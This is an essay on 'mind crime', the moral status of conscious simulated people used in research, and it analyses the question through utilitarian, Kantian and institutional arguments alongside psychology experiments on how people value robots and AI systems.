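In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for moral harm that a computer system does through its own internal processes. In a typical example, an advanced AI system predicts human behaviour by simulating people in enough detail that they are conscious. The simulated people suffer through whatever scenarios the system tests, and then it discards them. A mind crime can be an unintended by-product of a calculation, whereas the agency in Chalmers's case causes pain on purpose to study it.

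Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that this harm occurs regardless of how the system affects the outside world. Trillions of people could suffer and die inside a machine that has never hurt anyone outside it. Inspectors who looked only at the medical experiment's output, a list of promising drugs, would miss the suffering.

The word "crime" suggests that no result could justify the harm, but a utilitarian can't assume that.

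### What act utilitarianism permits

Act utilitarianism judges each act by its own consequences. Suppose a month of the disease is as bad as two good years are good. Each human who gets the treatment avoids that month and lives 40 more good years, so the treatment is worth 500 × 42 = 21,000 good years.

The researchers could get their patients in two ways. They could create adults who are already ill, with memories of a past that never happened, and who live for one month in pain. Or they could create people who spend 30 good years in a simulated town before the disease strikes. A fast computer might run those 30 years in a week, so the same humans would still be waiting for the treatment. (This assumes that subjective time is the right measure.)

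In the trolley cases, a utilitarian counts how much future the victims would lose. Here the patients will exist only if the project goes ahead, so she has to count their whole lives. A patient created ill has a life worth −2 good years, so 1,000 such lives total −2,000 good years. The treatment's benefit is more than ten times as large as this harm. An act utilitarian should therefore run the experiment, unless another method would give a better balance of benefit over suffering. The experiment would do more good than harm with any number of patients below 10,500.

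The people who first live for 30 good years have lives worth 28 good years each. If their welfare counts, creating them adds 28,000 good years even if nobody finds a treatment.

### Counting people who would not otherwise exist

People disagree about whether the simulated people's welfare should count in this way. On the total view it does, because the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, whoever has it. Others think only the interests of those who already exist matter when we choose. Still others give priority to suffering, and on the strictest version of this view nothing else counts. The table shows the balance in good years under each view, compared with not taking that step.

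| View | Create 1,000 patients already ill | Create 1,000 people who fall ill after 30 good years | Infect those people once the 30 years are over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +19,000 | +49,000 | −21,000 |
| Only existing people count | +21,000 | +21,000 | −21,000 |
| Only suffering counts | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

On the view that only existing people count, the patients don't matter when the researchers start the program but matter fully a moment later. Researchers who hold this view could start a program that nobody can stop and disregard the agony inside it. They would also have to see nothing wrong with conceiving a child who was certain to have a short life of pain. A common revision counts the misery of anyone an act brings into existence but does not treat creating happy people as a benefit. This rules out conceiving the child for no good reason, but it still permits the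 experiment, because a loss of 2,000 is much smaller than a gain of 21,000.

The strict suffering view forbids the experiment because it causes 1,000 months of illness and prevents only 500. But if the treatment would reach more than 1,000 humans, the same view would require the experiment. Because the view gives no weight to a painless death, it would also permit killing the patients if the researchers could keep them free of pain until they died, and it would permit killing a human in the same way.

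A milder version counts happiness too but gives suffering extra weight. If the experiment would save 500 humans, this view would forbid creating patients who are already ill only if suffering counted more than 20 times as much as happiness. For people who first have 30 good years, suffering would have to count more than 50 times as much. Most people who give suffering some priority wouldn't give it that much weight, so they too would probably have to permit the experiment.

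### A good life that ends in the laboratory

After 30 years in the simulated town, its residents could have 40 more good years if the computer ran for about nine more days. If they were infected, each would lose the equivalent of 42 good years, or 42,000 in total, while the humans would gain 21,000. An act utilitarian who started the project would therefore have to call it off.

By then, it doesn't matter that the residents owe their existence to the project. Even at the start, this is a weak excuse, because creating them and leaving them alone would produce 70,000 good years, better than the 49,000 from the whole project.

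The researchers might reply that nobody will pay for a simulated town unless it ends in an experiment. If the sponsors expect the researchers to call off the experiment, there will be no town and no treatment. On the total view, it could then be right to build in a timer that releases the disease automatically, since 49,000 good years are better than none. But suppose a couple would have a child only if a surgeon could take its heart on its thirtieth birthday. By the same reasoning, they should go ahead. Most people would say that the couple wronged their child, even if its 30 years were happy.

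Bostrom offers some support for creating good lives that contain suffering. In a passage quoted in Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013), he considers whether advanced civilisations would ban detailed simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering in them. Chalmers also lists ethical reluctance among the things that might prevent such simulations. Bostrom argues that creating a human race isn't clearly immoral, since we tend to think our own existence has great value. *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* suggests that he takes the suffering too lightly.

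His answer is reasonable for the 30 good years, but it doesn't help justify creating someone for a month of pain. It also doesn't excuse simulators for harm they could have left out. Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we do live in one, the badness of the world would seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. If we learned that they had started an epidemic here as a drug trial, we would hardly be satisfied to hear that most of the victims had enjoyed their lives until then.

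### Using people merely as a means

Critics of utilitarianism would say that these sums leave out the main objection. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to spare herself worse pain later, but the simulated patients suffer so that other people can benefit. Robert Nozick argued that a person used in this way gets no greater good in return, though "his is the only life he has".

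Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that everyone in need also has only one life. They add that most people already accept some uncompensated costs, such as taxes on high earners that help the poor. Taxation shows that compensation isn't always necessary, but it leaves the taxpayer with her life and most of her money. Chappell and Meissner also argue that we can use someone and still fully respect her if she would be morally required to accept being used. Few people except utilitarians think anyone must accept a month of agony and death for strangers, so this reply will mostly persuade people who already accept the utilitarian calculation.

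Another reply is that people would agree to such trade-offs in advance if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 patients created ill or the 500 humans would gain nearly 13 good years on average from the experiment. But the patients exist only if the experiment takes place, so anyone agreeing in advance would have to reason as someone who might never exist, and it isn't clear what such a person has to gain or lose.

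Critics also accuse utilitarians of treating people as interchangeable containers of welfare. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person's happiness separately and regret every loss. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others, and still mourn the one. This is a good answer to the charge of coldness, but a researcher who accepted it would still run the same experiment, while regretting the suffering it caused.

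Refusing to add up harms to different people wouldn't necessarily protect the patients either. Each patient created ill has a life worth −2 good years, while each untreated human loses 42, so the human has more at stake even when we compare one patient with one human. A rule that always favours the person with the worst life would protect the patient, but Chappell and Meissner point out that it would also have us give the most miserable person on Earth a lollipop instead of preventing a nuclear war that wouldn't affect her.

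The Kantian version of the objection holds that nobody may use a person merely as a means, however little that person loses. The researchers need the patients to be ill because the illness provides the data, whereas the driver's rescue in the trolley problem would still succeed if the five simulated people jumped clear. This difference explains why the experiment can seem worse than a rescue that kills just as many people, but an act utilitarian has to say that the difference doesn't matter in itself.

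### The case for a ban

A rule utilitarian, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them, can object to the experiment without appealing to Kant. In the medical case, the research succeeds by stipulation, but a rule for such research must also cover experiments that fail.

Suppose 100 laboratories each create 1,000 patients who are already ill. Each attempt does harm equal to losing 2,000 good years, and each success gains 21,000. If ten laboratories succeed, the research does slightly more good than harm. If only five do, it loses 200,000 good years and gains 105,000, so a ban would have been better. Patients are easy to copy, so laboratories might also create far more than they need. With 10,000 patients each, at least 96 of the 100 laboratories would have to succeed for the research to do more good than harm.

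People who design and use research simulations also tend to underestimate how easily others could misuse them, according to Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*. The intelligence agency, for example, would find good software for simulating patients in pain very useful.

This supports strict control, but a ban without exceptions is harder to defend. If a licensing board could reliably pick the ten best projects, allowing only those would produce more welfare than a complete ban. A rule utilitarian should prefer the ban only if the board would make so many mistakes, or come under so much pressure, that the exceptions did more harm than good.

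Some critics would reject the whole method. Elizabeth Anscombe, as *Reality+* recounts, thought consequentialism revealed a "corrupt mind", and wanted to judge acts with words such as "unjust", "brave" and "kind". By that standard, creating someone for a month of agony is cruel, however often the research succeeds.

### If the patients might not be conscious

The rule-utilitarian case for a ban depends heavily on whether the simulated patients are conscious. If hedonism is true and they feel nothing, the experiment doesn't harm them, and a ban would only deprive humans of treatments. But researchers usually can't be sure, so a workable rule would have to cover patients who might be conscious. The rule would then sometimes deprive humans of treatments to protect patients who feel nothing.

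The Kantian objection depends on what makes someone a person. If only a conscious being can be a person, an experiment on zombie patients uses nobody. If being able to reason and pursue a plan of life is enough, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue on Rawls's conception, it may be wrong to use a zombie with those abilities, so a Kantian could object to an experiment that a hedonist considers harmless.

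### Who would protect a simulated patient?

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that whether we may create conscious brain emulations depends largely on what others will do with their power over them. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a high chance of a decent life, on the condition that a man called Balthasar controls an implant that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always acted justly, but clearly wrong if they were selfish and enjoyed cruelty. Chomanski finds the answer much less clear in our world, where it depends on whether institutions give people selfish reasons to protect the child.

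Anders Sandberg's "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014) describes how anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy emulations. Sandberg proposed strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski objects that ordinary, imperfect people would have to enforce these protections, and we are assuming that we can't trust such people with power over emulations. He has similar doubts about licences and ethics boards, and finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect the subjects of existing research.

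Chomanski prefers to protect emulations through competition. They could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose citizenship in whichever country treated them best. This might work for emulations with jobs, but a woman created with a brain disease and a month to live has no wages and may not know that she is in a simulation. His suggestion for animal emulations, which can't make contracts, suits her better. He would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That could deter secret experiments, but only if the law already counted them as abuse.

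*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) takes a stricter position on conscious AI systems in general. It proposes five principles for research organisations to adopt voluntarily. For now, developers should try to build conscious systems only if this would significantly help to prevent the mistreatment of such systems or to understand the risks and benefits of AI consciousness. Developers must also take effective steps to minimise suffering. The other principles call for gradual development with outside advice, for keeping sensitive details from people who might misuse them, and for admitting uncertainty in public.

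Curing a human disease is not one of these objectives, so a project with only that aim would fail the test however many lives it might save. Butlin and Lappas set this limit because they think we know too little about how to build and use conscious systems safely. A project that meets one of the objectives may have other benefits, so a disease trial that also taught us how to detect suffering in emulations might qualify.

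The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further and stop all research on AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas reject this because developers may create conscious systems by accident, and research could teach them how to avoid doing so.

For experiments that go ahead, Butlin and Lappas suggest borrowing from the rules for human and animal subjects. Research on humans usually requires consent. Sentience Institute suggests that simulated testing could make consent possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, but a patient created ill can't agree beforehand to exist or to have the disease. Researchers could instead design patients who volunteer gladly. This is similar to training AI systems to be willing servants, which Steve Petersen defends and Schwitzgebel and Garza oppose. If the people who need a patient to die designed her to be eager to die, her eagerness is little evidence of consent.

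The rules for animal research, known as the three Rs, are to replace the subjects where possible, reduce their number, and refine the procedure to lessen harm. If the researchers could get the same result from 100 patients and halve their pain, the harm would fall from the equivalent of 2,000 good years to 100. An act utilitarian would insist on this too, since the extra suffering would do harm without improving the results.

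### Models too simple to suffer

The best solution would be to replace the simulated people with a model that was informative but felt nothing, if researchers could find one. Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why a research simulation would need to be total. Much medical research needs to simulate only part of a person. A simulated liver can show how quickly the body breaks down a drug, and hardly anyone would worry that it was conscious. The brain disease is a harder case, because the researchers need to know what patients will say and do.

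In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an AI system trying to explain human behaviour will look for the most accurate model, including one that predicts why people talk about the mystery of subjective experience. That model may be detailed enough to be a person. A highly detailed model of Yudkowsky might not be Yudkowsky, but if asked whether it was conscious, it would give his name and say that it seemed to be.

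He calls for a nonperson predicate, a test a computer could apply to a program to make sure the program contains no people. The test needs only two answers, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It may answer "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, as long as it never answers "definitely not a person" for one that contains a person. Butnaru, a contributor to LessWrong, adds that the test must not commit a mind crime itself, as it might if it ran a program to see whether anyone was inside.

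A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless. To help the researchers, it must clear some programs that are complex enough to model humans well enough for their work. Writing such a test requires knowing at least one kind of humanlike model that definitely feels nothing, but it doesn't require settling every question about consciousness.

Whether such a model could be accurate depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers is inclined to think that any system with human-level behaviour is likely to be conscious. If so, a model that reproduced everything a patient says and does would probably suffer as she does. A less ambitious model, trained on millions of medical records, might still predict how many patients will get headaches from a familiar drug without simulating anyone's brain. It would be less reliable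 for drugs that nobody has taken, which are the ones the researchers most need to test.

On some other theories, a simulation could be completely accurate without being conscious. Tononi and Koch hold that nothing running on a conventional computer is conscious. Chalmers doubts this, but says that if they are right, it might be smart to build systems on such computers, since these could do many useful things without having moral status. On Tononi and Koch's view, an exact simulation of a dying patient would feel nothing and would be as informative as a conscious one.

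But the researchers can't choose the theory that suits them. If there is a 10% chance that the patients feel what humans would feel, the expected loss from creating 1,000 of them already ill is 200 good years. That is much less than 2,000, but still a reason to look for something simpler.

The simpler, nonconscious model can be the better choice even if it is less accurate than a full simulation. If the simulated patients would certainly be conscious, creating them does as much harm as losing 2,000 good years, while the treatment does as much good as gaining 21,000. An act utilitarian should therefore use the nonconscious model unless the full simulation would raise the chance of finding the treatment by more than about 9.5 percentage points.

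Suppose the model has a 70% chance of finding it and the full simulation has a 90% chance. If the researchers could try only one, an act utilitarian would have to choose the simulation. But they can start with the model and create the patients only if it fails. This gives them at least a 90% chance of success and reduces the expected loss to the patients from 2,000 good years to 600.

The intelligence agency has less to gain from this approach. A crude model might be enough to predict how many prisoners will talk under torture. But if the agency wants to know exactly how agony changes a person's thoughts, a model is more useful the closer it comes to having those thoughts.

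## What do people choose in experiments?

Psychologists have rarely asked people to choose between an ordinary human and a simulated person. Most of their experiments use robots or chatbots, so the results apply to simulated people only by analogy. Unlike a simulated person, a robot has a body in our world, and its mind, if it has one, needn't resemble a human's.

The experiments also measure different things. Some pose a trade-off, in which saving one being means sacrificing another. Others measure moral concern, usually by asking how wrong it would be to harm something. Someone who thinks it very wrong to harm a robot might still sacrifice it to save a child, so a person's moral concern doesn't show what they would choose in a trade-off. A few measure behaviour by making participants pay for their choices.

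### One robot or a group of injured people

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked adults whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. Some participants first read a neutral story about the robot, while others read one that gave it human qualities.

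Participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but they hesitated more if the robot looked human or the story gave it experiences and thoughts. Many participants who read about the robot's supposed feelings were ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare it, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works. The press release doesn't give a number.

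A second experiment separated feelings from agency, the ability to act on one's own initiative. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that stories about feelings did more than stories about agency to make participants treat the robot like a person. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the dispute about Vulcans, who have agency without feelings. The result suggests that many people partly share Smithies's sense that feeling is what counts, though agency may also have made a difference.

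Participants' reluctance to sacrifice the robot doesn't show that they gave it much weight in a utilitarian calculation. If five injured people each have as much to lose as the robot, a utilitarian would sacrifice it even if it had full moral status. Someone who refuses is probably applying the ordinary rule against using one individual to save others, and the story about feelings seems to lead her to extend that rule to a robot.

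Chalmers's trolley problem reverses the numbers, with five simulated people against one human. A utilitarian who thinks robots count for nothing and one who thinks they count as much as humans would disagree about his case but agree about Nijssen's. To test his case, researchers would have to put several robots on one track and a single human on the other.

The stories may also have led participants to like the robot without believing it was conscious. The injured people were anonymous, but participants read about the robot, in some versions as a compassionate being, and people tend to care more about a victim they know something about. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University, reports that participants found the dilemma harder the more human the robot seemed. Liking the robot could explain this, just as readers can find it hard when a character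 they like dies in a novel.

### Substratism

*Substratism*, a preprint reporting five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants in total, looks at differences between people rather than between robots. It defines substratism as giving AI systems less moral value because their thinking and bodies are based on silicon and wires rather than flesh and blood. According to the preprint, people grant AI systems little moral concern even when the systems are described as indistinguishable from humans.

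The first study cut a long list of statements down to an eight-item scale that measures a single attitude, substratism. The next two studies confirmed the scale with new participants. Scores varied widely and were related to how threatening people found AI and how much they interacted with it. They had little or no relation to other prejudices, so substratism doesn't seem to be just a sign of general prejudice.

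In the last two studies, participants with higher scores on the scale were more inclined to put humans and other animals ahead of AI systems, both in moral dilemmas and in charity donations. Scores also predicted whether participants chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The result about animals is useful because loyalty to our own species can't explain it. Someone who saves a dog before an AI system must be favouring either living things or beings that she thinks can suffer. The choice resembles Chalmers's choice between a chicken and a planet of zombies, which divided people in his informal polls.

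These studies show which people tend to put humans first, but their correlations don't measure how many AI systems someone would sacrifice to save one human. For a utilitarian, preferring the human is a bias only if the person would still do so after becoming convinced that the computer feels as much as the human does. Someone who agrees with Godfrey-Smith that experience probably depends on what a brain physically does may save a human before a computer for that reason alone, without being prejudiced against computers.

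### Digital brains and video game characters

The closest finding on simulated people comes from a study of moral concern, not of trade-offs. Anthis and colleagues measured concern for 11 kinds of AI in an earlier study summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). Digital copies of human brains and humanlike robots received the most concern, followed by digital animal brains and animal-like robots. AI video game characters received the least.

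This order partly matches the philosophical arguments, since a brain emulation has the strongest case for consciousness and a scripted character has the weakest. But humanlike robots ranked as high as digital human brains, even though a robot with a human face can run a very simple program. The order also doesn't show how much concern the digital brains received, which may have been little even though they ranked first among the machines.

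In their own preregistered study, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 existing AI systems and, for comparison, 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100, with each participant rating half of the list. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The robot dog Jennie scored highest for feeling among the AI systems, but far below an ant. Yet when participants rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how well it deserved to be treated, every AI system scored above the rock and below the ant. People apparently give some moral protection to things they think feel nothing.

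The low scores may not carry over to simulated people, because all 14 systems already exist and none is a brain emulation. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) found in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* that people think future AI systems will have more emotional capacity than present ones, and value them more as feeling beings.

### Features that make harm seem worse

In a preregistered online experiment, 1,163 Americans each compared 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and chose which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. The instructions gave robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains as examples. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the descriptions varied at random on 11 features so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the choice. The table shows the effect of having a feature to a great extent, compared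 with not having it at all.

| Feature of the artificial being | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
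| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

The difference between the top two features was not statistically significant. Higher intelligence and a social purpose also raised the chance of being chosen.

A hedonist would look for signs that a being can suffer. Expressing emotions and avoiding damage may be such signs, though weak ones, since a programmer can easily produce both. Cooperation mattered more to participants than avoiding damage, even though it isn't a sign of suffering. They seem partly to have rewarded good behaviour, as if being useful or kind made a being's pain count for more. We don't usually say this about humans, since a rude patient's toothache is as bad as a polite one's.

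The preference for humanlike bodies puts simulated people at a disadvantage, because their bodies are virtual. The experiment found a difference of nearly 16 points between having a humanlike physical body and having no physical body, which suggests that people would protect an emulation on a server less than the same mind in a robot. A utilitarian would have to regard that as a mistake unless the robot had more to lose.

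Participants were also 8.2 points less likely to choose a being that existed as a subject of scientific experiments than one that existed to keep people company. The simulated patients in the medical case would belong to the less protected group, although the purpose of a disease trial does not lessen the pain.

All of these numbers come from choices between two artificial beings. They show what makes harming one seem worse than harming the other, but a participant could make every choice while thinking that harming either would hardly matter.

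### Adding sentience to the description

The conjoint experiment varied the beings' behavior but not their feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) varied sentience more directly. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 participants read about an AI system that was sentient, autonomous, both or neither. The researchers use "sentience" to mean the capacity to sense and feel, including pleasure and pain. In principle, comparing the system that was only sentient with the one that was neither isolates the effect of sentience.

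Describing AI as sentient or as autonomous increased moral consideration for it, but sentience had the larger effect. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. This supports the direction of Nijssen's result, using a larger sample and no rescue scene that might distract participants from the robot's mind.

Even so, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate sentience from autonomy. Participants who read that the system was sentient also thought it more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of described autonomy on perceived sentience. When people are told that a system has one mental capacity, they apparently infer that it has others. Smithies had the same worry about imagining Vulcans.

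Pauketat and colleagues measured moral consideration for AI in general, not just for the system in the description. One sentient program is no evidence that a spreadsheet can suffer, but it may persuade someone that machines could in principle have feelings, and it would then be reasonable for her to become a little more cautious about all of them.

### What children think

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared judgements about a human boy, a humanlike robot and a toy bear. Each participant heard about only one of the three, which was always called Drew. In one story a boy pushed Drew to the ground, and in another he called Drew a mean name. Participants then rated how much this had hurt Drew and how much Drew could feel things such as fear, hunger and happiness, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). The table gives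 the average ratings from 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults.

| Drew is | Hurt, according to children | Hurt, according to adults | Can feel, according to children | Can feel, according to adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 2.78 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| A robot | 2.40 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| A toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Adults rated the robot fairly high on planning, memory and self-control (1.79, against 2.49 for the boy), but these ratings didn't predict whether they thought it could be hurt. Their answers about its capacity to feel did predict this, though that result is less informative than it seems, because asking whether a push hurt Drew is close to asking whether Drew can feel pain.

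Adults thought the robot was hurt about as little as the toy bear, yet they wanted its attacker punished almost as much as the boy's. On the same scale, their punishment ratings were 0.37 points lower for the robot's attacker than for the boy's, and 0.93 points lower for the bear's. The adults may have been thinking of the damage to an expensive machine, or of what the attack revealed about the attacker. Either way, wanting to punish someone for harming a robot doesn't imply believing that the robot suffered.

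Across experiments with 415 children, Reinecke and colleagues found that older children answered more like adults. This suggests that people learn to deny feelings to robots as they grow up. It doesn't show that the children are right, because they also thought a push hurt the toy bear.

### Robots that match us in body and mind

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people value robots less than humans only because they doubt that robots have minds like ours. The robots in its six experiments were described as indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. If that doubt were the only reason, people should value these robots as much as humans.

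The first experiment had 204 participants. Some saw a picture of a present-day robot. Others saw a picture of a human, which the researchers described to some of them as a human and to the rest as an advanced humanoid robot. People felt less comfortable interacting with the supposed robot than with the human. The pictures for both came from the same set, so only the label could explain this difference. People still preferred the supposed robot to the present-day robots.

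In the second experiment, the researchers traced the discomfort to participants' refusal to believe that the robots had qualities such as consciousness, a soul and empathy. In the third, they linked this refusal to the robots' lack of biological origins. They had stipulated that the minds were alike, but many participants still believed that the robots' minds lacked something.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people refuse because they want to favour their own species and avoid feeling bad about using humanlike robots for unpleasant work. But a participant could reasonably refuse if she believes that consciousness requires biology. She would consider the robots zombies, and she wouldn't be denying the evidence, because nothing she could observe would settle whether they are conscious.

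Participants in the fourth experiment were told that the robots were capable of consciousness. They became more comfortable with the robots, but worries about human distinctiveness persisted. Those worries have nothing to do with how much a robot can suffer, so a utilitarian shouldn't count them against the robot. But the experiment concerned robots in commercial roles, and being uneasy about a robot receptionist is very different from being willing to let it die.

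The preregistered sixth experiment provides the best evidence of a motive. When the researchers presented the robots as workers in hazardous environments, participants became more inclined to deny that the robots could comprehend being harmed and showed less moral concern for them, although the danger of a job is not evidence of what the worker understands. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to research in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering after reading that they were food animals.

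The same motive could affect someone in Chalmers's trolley problem. Her wish to save the human might lower her estimate of the probability that the five are conscious from 30% to 15%. Because the break-even probability is 20%, the utilitarian calculation would then favor saving the human instead of the five. She would do better to settle on a probability before she knows whom the sacrifice would save.

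### Paying to spare a chatbot

The preprint *Moral Concern for AI* describes the AI Harm Game, in which 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, participants could earn a small bonus by "harming" the model, which then produced a vivid imitation of suffering. If they gave up the bonus, it produced a message of thanks.

Participants were generally sceptical that AI systems can suffer. They nevertheless harmed the model in an average of only 1.4 of the three rounds, so they gave up the money slightly more than half the time. An earlier version of the preprint, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, gives an average of 1.8 rounds, or 60% of the opportunities. Neither average shows whether most people sometimes took the money or whether some always took it and others never did. People became less willing to harm the model in later rounds. Women and older participants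 were more reluctant, and those who scored higher for selfishness or psychopathy were more willing.

Sceptical participants could have spared the model because they weren't certain that it felt nothing and the bonus was small, so their choices don't show that people care about beings they believe feel nothing. Suppose the bonus was ten cents, and a participant would pay $20 to prevent a human from experiencing the suffering described in the model's output. She should then refuse the bonus if she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that the suffering is real. Even if she was 98% sure that the model felt nothing, it would be consistent for her to spare it.

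She might also refuse because reading a long plea for mercy is unpleasant. In that case she is paying ten cents for her own comfort, and the benefit belongs on the human side of the sum. Some participants may have wanted to look kind to the researchers. The reluctance is real, but we can't tell from the game which of these reasons explains it. Nor does giving up ten cents to spare a chatbot show that someone would sacrifice a human life for one.

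In a virtual-reality trolley study, 147 participants decided the fate of virtual figures that stood in for real people. The researchers used the figures to make an ordinary trolley problem feel more immediate than it does on paper, not to measure how much people value virtual figures. If participants had seen the victims as scripted characters, they would have faced no dilemma. Whatever they chose, their choices are therefore evidence about how people treat ordinary humans.

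The Harm Game and the work on humanlike robots point to opposite errors. *Caring About Robots* predicts that we will treat unconscious machines as people because our emotions mislead us. Its example is a bomb-disposal robot with a face so cute that its operators can't bring themselves to risk it. De Freitas and colleagues expect us to deny that robots have minds even when they match us in every respect. Both predictions could be right, since we may feel more sympathy for a single machine that pleads with us than for a category of machines we only read about.

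### Doubt or discount

Across these experiments, people treat artificial beings better when they attribute feelings to them. In Nijssen's trade-off, attributing feelings to a robot made some participants less willing to sacrifice it. But the results don't show that people value a robot as much as a human once they consider it conscious. Nor do any of the experiments establish how many conscious simulated people would outweigh one ordinary human, which is the number needed for Chalmers's problem.

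Researchers would need to ask participants both for that number and for how likely they think it is that the simulated people are conscious. Suppose a participant says it would take 20 simulated people to outweigh one human, when each would lose as much as the human if conscious. If she thinks they have a 5% chance of being conscious, the 20 amount to one conscious person in expectation, so she gives a conscious simulated person the same weight as a human. If she thinks the chance is 25%, they amount to five conscious people, so she gives each a fifth of a human's weight. In general, if *n* is her number and *p* her probability, the weight she gives a conscious simulated person relative to a human is 1/(*np*), provided she thinks unconscious ones have nothing to lose.

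The gap that remains when people are asked to suppose that the minds are equal therefore reflects both doubt that simulated beings are conscious and a tendency to value them less. Some of the gap is probably bias, because people care less about beings that have dangerous jobs or lack flesh and blood, and neither trait is a good measure of suffering. If the rest is honest doubt about consciousness, the bias is smaller than the gap suggests. But if people doubt because they want to favour humans, as De Freitas and colleagues believe, the doubt is part of the bias.

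Even if experiments measured people's choices perfectly, a utilitarian couldn't decide what to do from those choices alone. If nine in ten people would sacrifice the five simulated people, she would count that opinion only for its effects.

The evidence can still affect how far we trust our reactions to a trolley problem. Chalmers and his critics both appeal to such reactions, and the experiments suggest that a humanlike face, a sympathetic story or an unpleasant job can alter them. Even a strong reaction is weaker evidence if we feel that the five must be spared partly because they have faces, or that they are only software partly because we need that to be true.
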